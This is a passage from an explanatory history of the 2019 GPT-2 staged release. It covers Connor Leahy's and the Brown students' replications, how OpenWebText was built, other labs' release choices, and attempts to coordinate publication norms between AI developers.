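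The same commenter thought that respect and status explained Leahy's reversal better than argument did. In this account, important people had taken Leahy seriously, and a principled essay about not publishing let him feel part of history after an embarrassing technical failure. The commenter later softened this claim, saying that Leahy had to be treated with respect before he would change his mind, and that the same argument delivered as abuse on an anonymous message board would probably have made him publish out of spite.

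The person who had started the discussion replied that if status explained Leahy's decision, an hour with friendly and prestigious people at OpenAI should have changed it, and it had not. Leahy had also promised to read every message he received, whoever sent it, and had answered many comments in substance, including rude ones. This is fair evidence against the status explanation, but the two calls differed in more than the arguments made. Leahy distrusted authority and had suspected OpenAI of greed, while he greatly admired MIRI's work, so the argument he found better also came from the person he was readier to believe. Nobody can tell from one case how much the argument and his trust each contributed. The answer has little bearing on whether the argument is sound, but it matters to anyone hoping to persuade the next person who replicates a withheld model, since that person may never have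 heard of MIRI.

Another commenter objected to the public deadline, saying the cooperative approach would have been to write to OpenAI privately, wait two or three days for an answer, and then warn it that the plan would become public in another two or three. Similarly, people who find a computer security flaw usually tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. OpenAI had even used the security field's term for this practice when it called its February decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Leahy did email OpenAI directly, but he sent the email at the same time as he published his post, so OpenAI had no advance notice.

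Defenders of the public route answered that it had worked better. The private talk with OpenAI had failed to persuade Leahy, and Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have got in touch without the public post. Someone also pointed out that norms are established partly by people seeing others follow them. The critic replied that Leahy could not have known in advance that a stranger would offer a better argument, and that he could have settled the matter privately and then published his reasoning. The critic seems right about what Leahy should have done on 6 June. Giving a few days' notice would have been almost no trouble, and he might have discovered that his scores were wrong before announcing them. He could still have asked the public for arguments afterwards.

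### From holding back to building an open GPT-3

About a year later, Leahy was trying to build and release a much larger model. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which was over 100 times the size of GPT-2, and let selected users send it text through an online service without giving them the weights. Leahy suggested on a chat server that it would be fun to build one, and someone replied "this but unironically". In July he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) says the group started out using Google's chips, which Leahy could still access from his "GPT-2 misadventures".

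OpenAI was again restricting a model partly on safety grounds, and Leahy was again preparing to release a copy, which seemed to go against his own 2019 argument against publishing. In a 2021 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, he explained his decision mostly in terms of trust. He said he still thought OpenAI had been wrong about GPT-2, but that its worry had been reasonable and he had behaved badly by shaming people for it. Since then he had stopped trusting the company, because it had become too commercial for him and many of the safety researchers he looked up to had left. He also thought the most dangerous thing OpenAI had done was to show everyone that making models bigger works.

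EleutherAI's reasons for releasing its models did not depend on anyone's opinion of OpenAI. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models, which few academics can afford to train. The group also held that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. Because GPT-3 had been in use for some time without causing a catastrophe, the group was confident that models of that size were not a threat to the world. But it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

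Leahy has said he never believed in publishing everything. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, an interview recorded after EleutherAI had released several models, he said that somebody will eventually build a truly dangerous system and that it would be good if they were able to withhold it. He said elsewhere that EleutherAI had delayed or withheld some of its discoveries. He and Black later left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company that does not publish its models by default.

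Leahy kept the first half of his 2019 argument, that a dangerous model is coming and that researchers should learn to be careful beforehand. He seems to have dropped the duty to defer when another developer raises a concern. EleutherAI replaced it with a rule that the group may copy existing models but should not be the first to release something far beyond them. The reasons for the change are only partly specific to GPT-3. People had more experience with GPT-3 by 2021 than with the full GPT-2 in June 2019, and its larger size made it more useful for safety research. But OpenAI had published a paper explaining how to build GPT-2 as well, and the full model already existed when Leahy made his copy, so EleutherAI's rule would have allowed him to release it on 1 July as planned.

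## The Brown University release and the argument that withholding was futile

On 20 August 2019, OpenAI published the 774M model and noted that nobody had yet publicly released a language model with 1,558 million parameters. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan, 23, and Vanya Cohen, 24, posted a copy of GPT-2 at that size, called OpenGPT-2, for anyone to download. Leahy had held his copy back to support a norm he hoped would form. Gokaslan and Cohen thought it was pointless for OpenAI to withhold its model because people who wanted to misuse it could build their own, and they offered their copy as proof.

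### How they built OpenGPT-2

Leahy had written his own training program and guessed at the settings that OpenAI's paper left out. Gokaslan and Cohen started with working code for Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that writes imitation news articles. Grover's developers, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had published the code but at first restricted access to the largest version's weights. In *有人做出了中文版GPT-2,可用于写小说、诗歌、新闻等;15亿参数版GPT-2被两名研究生复现*, an article for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, 乾明 (2019) reports that the students modified this code to train a model on next-word prediction, GPT-2's task. They changed few of Grover's hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Grover's developers had trained it on a similarly large body of text, so most of the settings could be reused.

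This probably spared the students the kind of failure Leahy had, because they could reuse values that a professional team had already tried.

Gokaslan and Cohen also needed training text, so they built OpenWebText, a substitute for OpenAI's unpublished WebText. According to the *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, they took the web addresses from a large archive of Reddit posts, removed duplicates and links to anything other than web pages, and downloaded the rest on several machines in parallel. They extracted the articles with Newspaper, one of the two programs OpenAI had used, and removed non-English pages with a tool from Facebook.

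Then they looked for near-duplicates, which are common on the web because many newspapers print the same agency story with a new headline or an extra paragraph. They broke each document into its 5-grams, meaning every run of five consecutive words, and compared documents by the 5-grams they had in common. The usual measure for two such sets $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

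which is the number of 5-grams found in both documents divided by the number found in either. Gokaslan and Cohen set the limit at 0.5. Suppose two 500-word articles share a passage of 350 words. Each article has 496 5-grams, of which 346 are shared, and there are 646 different ones in total (if none occurs twice in the same article). The similarity is about 0.54, so they count as duplicates. If the shared passage is only 300 words long, the similarity is about 0.43 and both articles stay.

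Checking every pair among 8 million documents would take about 32 trillion comparisons. The students avoided this with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts documents into groups so that similar ones are likely to end up together. They then only had to compare documents within each group.

Finally, they dropped documents of fewer than 128 tokens. That left 8,013,769 documents and 40 gigabytes of text, almost exactly the size Radford and colleagues reported for WebText. The two collections could still differ a good deal in content. The students said they could not guarantee that their processing matched OpenAI's in detail, and Gokaslan and Cohen (2019) acknowledged in *OpenWebText Corpus* that the dataset could probably be better, given how little OpenAI had released about the original.

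According to WIRED, Google supplied an estimated $50,000 worth of computing through credits it gives to academic institutions. Gokaslan and Cohen, like Leahy, therefore did not have to pay for the most expensive part of the work.

### How good the copy was

OpenGPT-2 was a much better copy of GPT-2 than Leahy's. 乾明 reported that its perplexity was close to the original's on several standard datasets. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that the students' figures suggested a model slightly less powerful than the full GPT-2, and that nobody had had time to test it properly.

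The samples are harder to judge. The students gave their model a prompt that OpenAI had used to demonstrate GPT-2, an angry rejection of the idea that recycling is good for the world. GPT-2 had written that recycling contributes to obesity, heart disease and cancer. OpenGPT-2 wrote that recycling takes time, money and energy without solving the problem, which is arguably more persuasive. But one sample from each model is too little for a comparison, and 乾明 notes that Reddit users disagreed about OpenGPT-2's quality. WIRED tried both models and found that both often made nonsensical leaps.

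The remaining gap in quality hardly matters for judging the release, because someone who wanted to mass-produce text would not care whether the replica's perplexity was a few per cent higher than OpenAI's.

### The unanswered email

Gokaslan and Cohen told WIRED that they had tried to inform OpenAI by contacting the lead author of the GPT-2 paper but never heard back. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that this researcher "gets a lot of email" and that the policy team was watching a separate address that the company had advertised in its blog posts. The two sides made contact on the Thursday, after a tweet about the release began circulating among AI researchers.

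The students therefore published without hearing what OpenAI told other replicators about the risks. It might not have changed their minds, since Leahy's call with OpenAI had not changed his. They could have looked harder for the right address, but OpenAI's plan depended on what replicators decided, so it should have expected some of them to write to the wrong address. OpenAI had a similar problem contacting others. It said in a footnote to its August announcement that talking to other groups about unreleased models was difficult, partly because it was unclear whom to approach.

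### The argument from futility

The students argued that if they could build a full-size GPT-2, very many other people could too, because they were new to language modelling and had needed only a published paper, public code and some free computing. Gokaslan told WIRED that a high school student could probably do it with guidance. Anyone determined to misuse such a model could therefore make one, so withholding the weights denied them to honest users without stopping the people OpenAI feared. Cohen also held that release helps defenders, because he considered large language models the best tools for detecting text written by such models, although OpenAI later got better results with a detector based on a different kind of model. On this argument, publishing is reasonable if withholding has drawbacks and prevents no misuse.

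Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) interviewed Gokaslan for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and report that the students wanted to show that publishing only part of GPT-2 was futile because a malicious actor could easily replicate it. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, likewise told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, though she thought it might set a useful precedent.

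Gokaslan and Cohen also had a separate reason for publishing, which was that they thought release would be harmless. They doubted that such software was much of a risk yet. They also read OpenAI's August report as evidence that the 774M model was about as good as the full one at producing fake news, so their copy would add little to what OpenAI had just released. Unlike the futility argument, which is meant to hold even if the model is dangerous, this argument doesn't depend on anyone else being able to train the model.

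The students relied on thin evidence that their release would be harmless. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the November version of OpenAI's report, that readers in Cornell's early test saw only the three or four most readable of 20 articles from each model. But Cornell's larger follow-up, which used articles that weren't hand-picked, also found little difference between the 774M model and the full one, so the students' guess was about right.

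If it was right, the Brown release did little damage because OpenAI had published a nearly equivalent model two days before. We can't infer from this whether OpenAI had achieved anything by withholding its larger models until then, or whether withholding a more dangerous model that was equally easy to copy would make sense. On those questions, the futility argument has to be judged without support from this point.

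### Could very many others have done it?

Gokaslan and Cohen had no experience with language models, but they had computer science degrees from a research university and a donor who covered $50,000 of computing. The citation for OpenWebText also names two Brown professors, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex. It does not show how much they contributed, but few people who want to send spam have access to that kind of expert advice.

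Grover's code matters more because its developers revealed the model in May, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Before then, a beginner would have been in the same position as Leahy, whose attempt failed. The Brown copy therefore shows how easy replication was in August for someone with tested code, but it is weaker evidence of how easy it was in February. Replication became easier as other groups published their code, so the students' success depended partly on the openness of a more experienced team.

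Cost also matters. In the same article, 乾明 describes a developer in Nanjing, Zeyao Du, who had published code for training GPT-2 models in Chinese. One example came from a model of about 80 million parameters, roughly a twentieth of the size of the full GPT-2, trained on four ordinary graphics cards. Du may not have been aiming for a bigger model, but the example gives some idea of what people were doing on their own hardware in 2019.

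An intelligence agency could easily pay a $50,000 bill, and a successful criminal business might pay it, but a teenager who wants to flood a forum with abuse would not. The students' claim, which WIRED paraphrases as applying to "anyone with some programming skills and motivation", leaves out the donor who covered their bill.

Brundage conceded part of the point to WIRED, saying the students had shown how wider access to powerful computers and AI skills was increasing the number of people who could do such work. His conclusion is more careful than the students' own, and their replication supports it well.

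### Being able to build a model and wanting to misuse it

The futility argument is that many people could build the model, so the people who would misuse it could too. But those may be very different groups. In 2019 most people who could train a large language model were researchers, engineers or students with good prospects and little reason to write fake reviews. According to WIRED, none of the earlier replicators known to OpenAI had released a full-size copy. The ability to build the model was already fairly common, but it had so far led to no misuse that OpenAI knew of.

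When somebody publishes a model's weights, people only need to be able to run the model, not train it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people could train a full-size copy, a million could run a downloaded one, and one in 1,000 people in each group would use it for fraud or propaganda. Publishing the weights would then raise the number of potential misusers from ten to 1,000, even though thousands of people could already replicate the model.

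Shevlane and Dafoe describe the people most affected by a publication as being in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, skilled enough to use what is published but unable to produce it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new scientific idea helps experts who had not thought of it, code helps people who could not have written the program from the paper, and weights help people who cannot pay for the training. By August 2019 the public already had the GPT-2 paper and Grover's code, so OpenGPT-2 mainly added the weights. The students also shared a notebook on Google Colab, which lets people run programs on Google's computers through a web browser, so users did not need a suitable machine of their own.

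The obvious reply is that total harm matters more than the number of misusers. If one government's propaganda office would do more damage than 1,000 amateurs, and that office can train its own model, then publishing the weights changes the total harm very little. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable, since many others have less access to talent and computing. That is fair, but they don't say how the harm is distributed, and nobody knew this for language models in 2019.

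### OpenAI's three tiers of malicious actors

Solaiman and colleagues sort potential misusers into three tiers by skill and resources, which makes it easier to see whom withholding could affect.

The lowest tier consists of people with little skill or money, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. They could not have trained GPT-2, and many could not have done much with a file of weights until somebody built a simple interface for it. Starting in May 2019, a website called Talk to Transformer let anyone try the smaller GPT-2 models. Solaiman and colleagues compare the danger to that of deepfake apps and ready-made tools for knocking websites offline, where one capable person's work lets many unskilled people cause harm.

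The middle group has moderate programming skills and is willing to build a malicious product, such as a tool for spamming websites. This group fits the Goldilocks zone best. Its members could easily have connected a published model to a forum or social network, and programmers had already used the smaller GPT-2 models to build Reddit and Discord bots for more innocent purposes. Training the full model themselves would have been possible, but it would have meant months of work on an unfamiliar subject and paying for the computing. Spammers have cheaper options, including hiring people to write.

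The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims that often work for a state. OpenAI considered them the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2, and said it knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Withholding the weights would have cost such a group some money and delayed it by a few weeks or months, so the students were essentially right that withholding was futile against this tier.

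In OpenAI's report, Solaiman and colleagues nearly concede the case that withholding was futile. They write that "security through obscurity" (protecting something by keeping its details secret) was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated actors could replicate the results. Yet they conclude that staged release would mainly affect the low and middle tiers. The two statements are compatible if "motivated" means willing to spend months and tens of thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not stop those people. It could make things harder for everyone else, but only until someone published a copy they could download.

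Gokaslan and Cohen released their full-size replication of GPT-2 on 22 August. Before then, people in the lower two tiers had no public full-size version to download, and the students had not shown that such people could build one. After the release, those people could download the model instead of building it. The release was meant to demonstrate that withholding was futile, but to a large extent it made withholding futile. The protection it removed was small, though, because the 774M model was already public.

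### Would somebody else have published it?

A defender of the students could argue that somebody was bound to publish a copy soon, instead of claiming that misusers would train their own models. This was plausible, since at least half a dozen groups had a copy. The Gradient's early essay against OpenAI's decision, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, had already argued that others would independently replicate any discovery within years, if not months.

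Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this consideration out and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", instead of estimating the effect of their own decision. Without such a rule, six groups could all publish because each expects one of the other five to do so, and each could say afterwards that its prediction was correct.

The rule makes more sense as a correction for bias than as a forecast of harm. If another group were certain to post the same weights tomorrow, withholding them today would protect people for only one day. But nobody is ever certain, and researchers who have just finished an exciting project have strong reasons to overestimate how soon others will publish. In August 2019 the students could point to several groups with copies, but none of those groups had released theirs, which was at least as relevant to the forecast as their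 ability to do so.

### Did the proof require a download?

If Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to show that two newcomers could replicate GPT-2, building the model was enough. They could have published their scores, their dataset and some samples, as Leahy had done in June, and kept the weights private.

Leahy's mistaken scores show that outsiders can check a claim much more easily when they can run the model. But not all of them need access. A few independent testers could have confirmed that OpenGPT-2 was good, which would have proved the students' point about replication just as well, though with some delay and less publicity.

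In his interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan accepted some delay but thought OpenAI's delay of several months was too long. He compared GPT-2 to a software flaw, where the delay before publication is often only about a month. A software company can often write a patch, send it to users automatically and fix the flaw completely in that time, but no comparable repair exists for readers' habit of trusting text that sounds human. The time it takes to fix software is therefore a poor guide to how long to withhold a text generator.

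This doesn't show that OpenAI was right to delay longer. Gokaslan could have argued that OpenAI had set no clear task to finish before releasing the model, which would have been a better criticism than comparing the number of months.

### What happened after the release

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November, 75 days after the students' release, and most people then had little reason to use the students' slightly weaker copy. During those 75 days, anyone could download a full-size model that OpenAI had not cleared for release. If the model had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared in February, some sign of harm might have appeared.

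None did, at least in public. Solaiman and colleagues had been watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and found only a few explicit plans for misuse. Talk of misusing GPT-2, much of which they attributed to the press coverage in February, had already declined by the middle of May. By November they considered the threat from less skilled actors less immediate than they had thought.

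Such monitoring can miss a lot, since a spammer who used OpenGPT-2 well would have produced text that nobody recognised as machine-written. Eleven weeks is also short, and OpenAI noted that building these tools into a working operation is slow. Even so, the results fit the students' view that GPT-2 was not very dangerous.

Solaiman and colleagues found that the people who discussed misusing GPT-2 had a limited technical understanding of machine learning. Such people could not have trained their own copy, so OpenAI was keeping the full model from them, contrary to what the Brown students argued. But they probably could not have done much with the weights either, so OpenAI gained little by withholding them.

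Researchers who wanted to train something comparable to GPT-2 kept using OpenWebText, the students' version of WebText, long after the students' model had fallen out of use. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, it was the most downloaded of about 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023. Downloads peaked at about 1.2 million in February. One program can download the same file many times, so these figures don't measure the number of users, but Gokaslan was probably right to call the dataset a "de facto industry standard". He attributed this to OpenAI's decision never to release its own dataset or training code.

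EleutherAI, the group Leahy co-founded, built a larger successor to OpenWebText. *OpenWebText2* covers Reddit posts from 2005 to April 2020 and contains about 17.1 million documents, more than twice as many as the original. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, suzyahyah (2025) still used OpenWebText to retrain the smallest GPT-2.

OpenWebText, a dataset of 40 gigabytes of articles, was of almost no use to spammers and other less capable misusers. It mainly helped people who could already train models, including some who worked on defences. Brown University lists RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, among the systems developed with the help of the dataset. OpenAI then used RoBERTa to build the detector for GPT-2 text that it published in November.

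## Other groups that could have published, and attempts to coordinate

When Gokaslan and Cohen released OpenGPT-2 in August 2019, several other groups had a similar model and had not published it. Labs can hold back at the same time for unrelated reasons. One might fear misuse, another might want to sell access, and a third might never get round to uploading the model. They are holding back together only if each waits partly because it expects the others to wait, or because they have agreed to. Otherwise, any of them can publish as soon as its own reason lapses, without breaking an agreement.

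### The groups OpenAI did not name

In its August post, OpenAI said its talks with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 showed that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It added that "multiple organizations" had built systems capable of training a full-size model or had publicly discussed training larger ones, and that none had released a model with 1.558 billion parameters.

OpenAI did not name the groups or say how close their copies were to GPT-2, or whether all of them were full-size. Leahy was probably counted among the groups, since he had spoken to the company in June. If the August count includes him, at least one of the replications was worse than the smallest GPT-2. In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues refer more loosely to "researchers who created similar language models to GPT-2", a description that would also cover models not intended as copies.

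OpenAI also did not explain why the groups had held back. They may have agreed with its concerns, but the post gives no evidence of that. The count also leaves out any group that did not want to talk to OpenAI, and a company with a secret copy had little reason to mention it to a competitor. The statement is decent evidence that copying GPT-2 was no longer rare by August, but it reveals very little about how many people had held back out of caution.

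### Groups that followed OpenAI's example

More is known about five groups that announced their work.

| Group | Largest model | Announced | What the public could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | 1.5 billion parameters | May 2019 | Code and smaller models; the largest model from 17 September |
| Hugging Face | Size not stated | May 2019 | A chatbot demonstration, but not its large GPT-2 model |
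| AI21 | Size not stated | By August 2019 | A version with 345 million parameters |
| NVIDIA | 8.3 billion parameters | By August 2019 | Training code |
| Salesforce (CTRL) | 1.63 billion parameters | September 2019 | All trained models |

Grover is the clearest case of imitation. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a model with GPT-2's architecture, trained on 120 gigabytes of news. A user supplies details such as a headline, an outlet and a date, and Grover writes the article. Collecting the data cost about $10,000 and training the largest version about $25,000. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda websites, readers rated the results as more trustworthy than the originals (2.42 against 2.19 out of 3). Grover was arguably a better tool than GPT-2 for producing misleading news, the first danger on OpenAI's list.

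Grover's developers published the code and the smaller models, and offered the largest, Grover-Mega, to researchers who applied. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, wrote in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this arrangement. By July, more than 30 research teams had the weights.

Zellers and colleagues shared the model this widely because they thought defenders needed it. They turned Grover models of different sizes into detectors and tested them on an equal mix of real articles and articles by Grover-Mega. The largest detector classified 91.6% correctly, the 355-million-parameter one 79.5%, and the smallest 71.3%. Guessing would get 50%. On these figures, a researcher who had only the smaller models was at a real disadvantage against a propagandist who had trained a big one. This is a good reason not to withhold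 a model from everybody, but it supports sharing with people who build detectors more than it supports a public download. Solaiman and colleagues replied that publishing a generator also enables misuse, and that detectors can fail.

The restriction on Grover-Mega was also only partial, because the team let the public use Grover through a website. Jonathan Fly, a blogger who tried it in May, wrote in *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector* that the site ran the full-size model and was "a bit like getting a back door to the full-size GPT-2". The team briefly switched the site to a smaller model and then switched it back. A website is still easier to control than a released model file, because its owner can slow it down or turn it off.

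On 17 September the team made Grover-Mega available to everyone. It gave three reasons in the project's notes, which the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces: several months had passed, few people outside research would find the model useful, and other large language models were already public. OpenAI had used a similar argument in May, when it published its 355M model partly because many others could train one. The Grover team had followed OpenAI's cautious approach, but it had not promised to wait as long as OpenAI did, and other groups' releases gave it a reason to stop waiting.

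Hugging Face also seems to have imitated OpenAI, though fewer details are available. In May it released a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 and discussed the ethics of the release, but withheld what OpenAI calls "the large GPT-2 model". OpenAI counted Hugging Face and the Grover team as the two groups that had explicitly adopted an approach like its own.

### Commercial reasons, and no stated reason at all

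According to OpenAI, AI21 released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and pointed out that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 in size. AI21 may have been deferring to an emerging norm or trying to avoid bad publicity.

AI21 may also have kept its weights private for business reasons. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* reports that AI21 later planned to offer a much larger model as a paid service, in competition with OpenAI. A company that expects to sell access has a reason to keep its weights private whether or not they are dangerous. The later plan does not prove that AI21 was thinking this way in 2019, and the company may have had both motives. But restraint that suits a company's business is weak evidence for a norm, since nobody has seen what the company would do if caution hurt its business.

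The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. Its paper, *MegatronLM*, is mainly about engineering. The model was too big for the memory of one chip, so the researchers split each layer across eight chips and used 512 in total. The model's perplexity on WikiText-103, the test made of Wikipedia articles, was 10.81, compared with 17.48 for the full GPT-2.

NVIDIA published the code and invited others to reproduce and extend the work. In its announcement, it did not offer the weights of the 8.3-billion-parameter model, explain their absence, or mention misuse. Worry about copies seems an unlikely reason for withholding the weights, since the published code made copying easier. A simpler explanation is that NVIDIA wanted to demonstrate what its chips could do and had little interest in distributing the model. Code for training across hundreds of chips may also help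 sell chips more directly than a free model would.

Many research groups never upload their trained models, because preparing them for others to use takes work and brings little reward. A missing download is therefore a sign of caution only if the developer says so. Of the four named groups that kept something back, two said they were following OpenAI's example or had visibly adopted it, one had mixed or unclear motives, and one showed no sign of concern. If the unnamed groups were similar, perhaps half shared OpenAI's worry, though four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate.

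### Salesforce checked its model and published it

Salesforce, a business software company, released CTRL in September and called it the largest language model yet made public. It had about 5% more parameters than GPT-2, but fewer if the parameters that represent the vocabulary are excluded. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) reports a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, each with its own 1,280 parameters, or about 320 million in total. The equivalent figure for GPT-2 is about 80 million.

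CTRL matters more for the control it gives users than for its size. During training, each text began with labels, called control codes, that described its source or type. A user can supply a label and get matching text, such as a product review with a chosen star rating. OpenAI had needed to fine-tune GPT-2 on Amazon reviews to do that, whereas anyone who downloaded CTRL could do it immediately.

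Keskar and colleagues considered and rejected OpenAI's kind of restraint. They argued that openness is central to science, and that "self-moratoriums", in which researchers voluntarily hold off, had historically proved inadequate for governing technologies with many uses. Instead, they asked for a pre-release review from experts from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit through which companies, universities and campaign groups discuss how to develop AI responsibly. The team also imagined possible misuses in a planning exercise, wrote a code of conduct for users, and asked users to email the company about how they were using the model.

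These steps had some value but little power to prevent harm. Keskar and colleagues admit that the code of conduct had no legal force, and a spammer was unlikely to write in. The outside review could have mattered more, though Salesforce apparently kept the decision for itself. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* adds that external members of its ethics council also gave advice, but neither account reports what any of the reviewers recommended or whether they could have stopped the release.

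Still, CTRL is some evidence that a publication norm was forming. OpenAI had wanted developers to think about what to publish and what to check first. Salesforce did so publicly within seven months of the GPT-2 announcement, though it decided to release its model. A norm of checking before release can spread without a norm of withholding, and it may spread more easily because developers give up less by following it.

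### What OpenAI could not find out

Solaiman and colleagues write that, before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether other labs would build and publish similar systems, or how quickly. OpenAI therefore could not tell whether withholding the weights would gain it two years or two months.

The announcement did not solve this problem. Researchers normally keep results private until their paper is ready, and Solaiman and colleagues say that OpenAI was "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". This is a little surprising, since OpenAI had spoken with more than five replicators. Perhaps it heard mainly from groups that had already finished and were happy to talk, but could not follow work in progress or learn anyone's plans.

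A lab has good reasons not to answer questions about its progress. If it says that it has a copy, or will have one in three months, it reveals its position to a competitor. OpenAI acknowledged that such conversations involve "talking candidly about proprietary systems" and that there was no established process for them. An honest answer can also be wrong, as when Leahy announced in June that he had replicated GPT-2 and the error was discovered only when OpenAI helped him recalculate his scores.

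Without such information, labs may fail to wait even when all of them want to. Suppose a lab is willing to hold its model for nine months as long as nobody else is about to publish. It sees no public copy, but it can't tell whether nobody else has a model, several other groups are also waiting, or one of them is about to release. If the lab fears a release, it may decide that waiting is pointless and publish first, causing the release the others hoped to avoid. Better communication would help here even if nobody changed their mind about the risk.

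Coordination would not help with a group that wants to publish regardless of what the others do. Gokaslan and Cohen thought that release was harmless and withholding was futile, so learning that five other groups were waiting would have given them no obvious reason to wait too.

### Sharing agreements and conversations between labs

OpenAI's most concrete attempt to coordinate with other groups was a contract for sharing unreleased models. Under the terms summarised by Solaiman and colleagues, a partner could use the model only for approved internal research, could not pass it on or use it commercially, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. The partner also had to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block the paper only on safety grounds.

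The arrangement let outsiders study the larger models before release, which helped OpenAI make its later decisions. But a developer that can block research on its own model might be tempted to call an embarrassing finding unsafe, and the summary mentions no independent judge of such claims. The terms also gave the partner unlimited liability while tightly limiting OpenAI's.

A more basic problem with using the contract to coordinate publication was that it bound only people who received the model from OpenAI, not groups that had trained their own. At most, it might have persuaded some researchers that they did not need to build a copy, but only if it had reached many more people. OpenAI had four research partners, after what it describes as extensive negotiation. It concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone, but published a template for others to adapt. It also suggested vetting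 researchers once and then giving them access to several models, as some genetics projects do with data. However, more partners would mean more chances of a leak.

The Grover team reached more than 30 groups with an application form, but Zellers was not satisfied with this either, according to The Gradient piece. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and the team had made up the rules "in a completely unilateral way", so the next developer might choose different ones. Zellers suggested that when researchers submit a paper about a risky model, others could study a smaller version and reviewers could vote on whether to publish the full weights. That would take the decision away from the developer, who has the most to gain from it. But it would only work on people who submit papers and accept the vote, and Leahy and the Brown students announced their copies in blog posts.

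To address the information problem, Solaiman and colleagues recommended that labs build communication channels and experiment with ways of talking to each other. They did not propose a particular channel, a list of contacts or any duty to reply. Some conversations had been useful, including those with the Grover team, but they depended on who happened to write to whom. Even a list of contacts would have been an improvement, since the Brown students' email went to a researcher who never answered it.

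Google might have been able to coordinate some of these groups. It had lent Leahy his chips and supplied the Brown students' computing, and the Grover and CTRL papers both thank its TPU team for help. Google could have reached all four groups by asking everyone who trained a large text generator on its machines to discuss release plans first. The request would not have reached NVIDIA, and a determined group could have rented computers elsewhere. But a supplier knows who is using hundreds of its chips at once, and OpenAI did not have that information.

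### The Partnership on AI's work on publication norms

OpenAI and the Partnership on AI hosted a discussion of publication norms in March 2019 and began a joint project in June. The project was meant to gather the views of companies, researchers and people affected by AI, and to explore practices such as staged release and internal review. Solaiman and colleagues say some members were already trying out processes based on the project. Their examples are Salesforce's release of CTRL and a competition to detect faked videos, for which Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon consulted a committee the Partnership had set up.

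That was quick for a new project, but only CTRL involved the release of a large language model, and that model was published in full. The project had still not published its results when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. The Partnership's recommendations followed in 2021, too late to affect any decisions about GPT-2.

By the end of 2019, developers had borrowed parts of OpenAI's approach without agreeing on a common one. Some released models in stages, some shared them with selected researchers, and one invited outside review. No group had committed to wait for another, and they had no common test for which models called for caution. Release practices continued to vary in later years. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service and downloadable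 weights in between. These levels give developers shared terms for describing their choices, but developers who use the same terms can still make different choices.

### The 2026 proposal for joint limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a much more ambitious kind of coordination. According to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want labs to agree on how far their systems may surpass human ability, and to go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure. Such an agreement would restrain labs when they build a model as well as when they decide whether to publish it. If labs reported their scores, each would also have some of the information about the others that OpenAI lacked in 2019.

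Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), which published his company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He said that limiting it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The first objection applies even to small copies of GPT-2, since Thomas's models predicted text better than the original but followed instructions less well after fine-tuning. The two competitors have discussed a common measure in public, which OpenAI did not manage to arrange in 2019, but neither has yet agreed to a limit.

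## The risk that the most optimistic group decides for all

If several groups hold the same model and have not agreed on what to do with it, the group most optimistic about publishing decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They showed that it leads to too many harmful acts even when everybody means well and nobody is biased towards acting.

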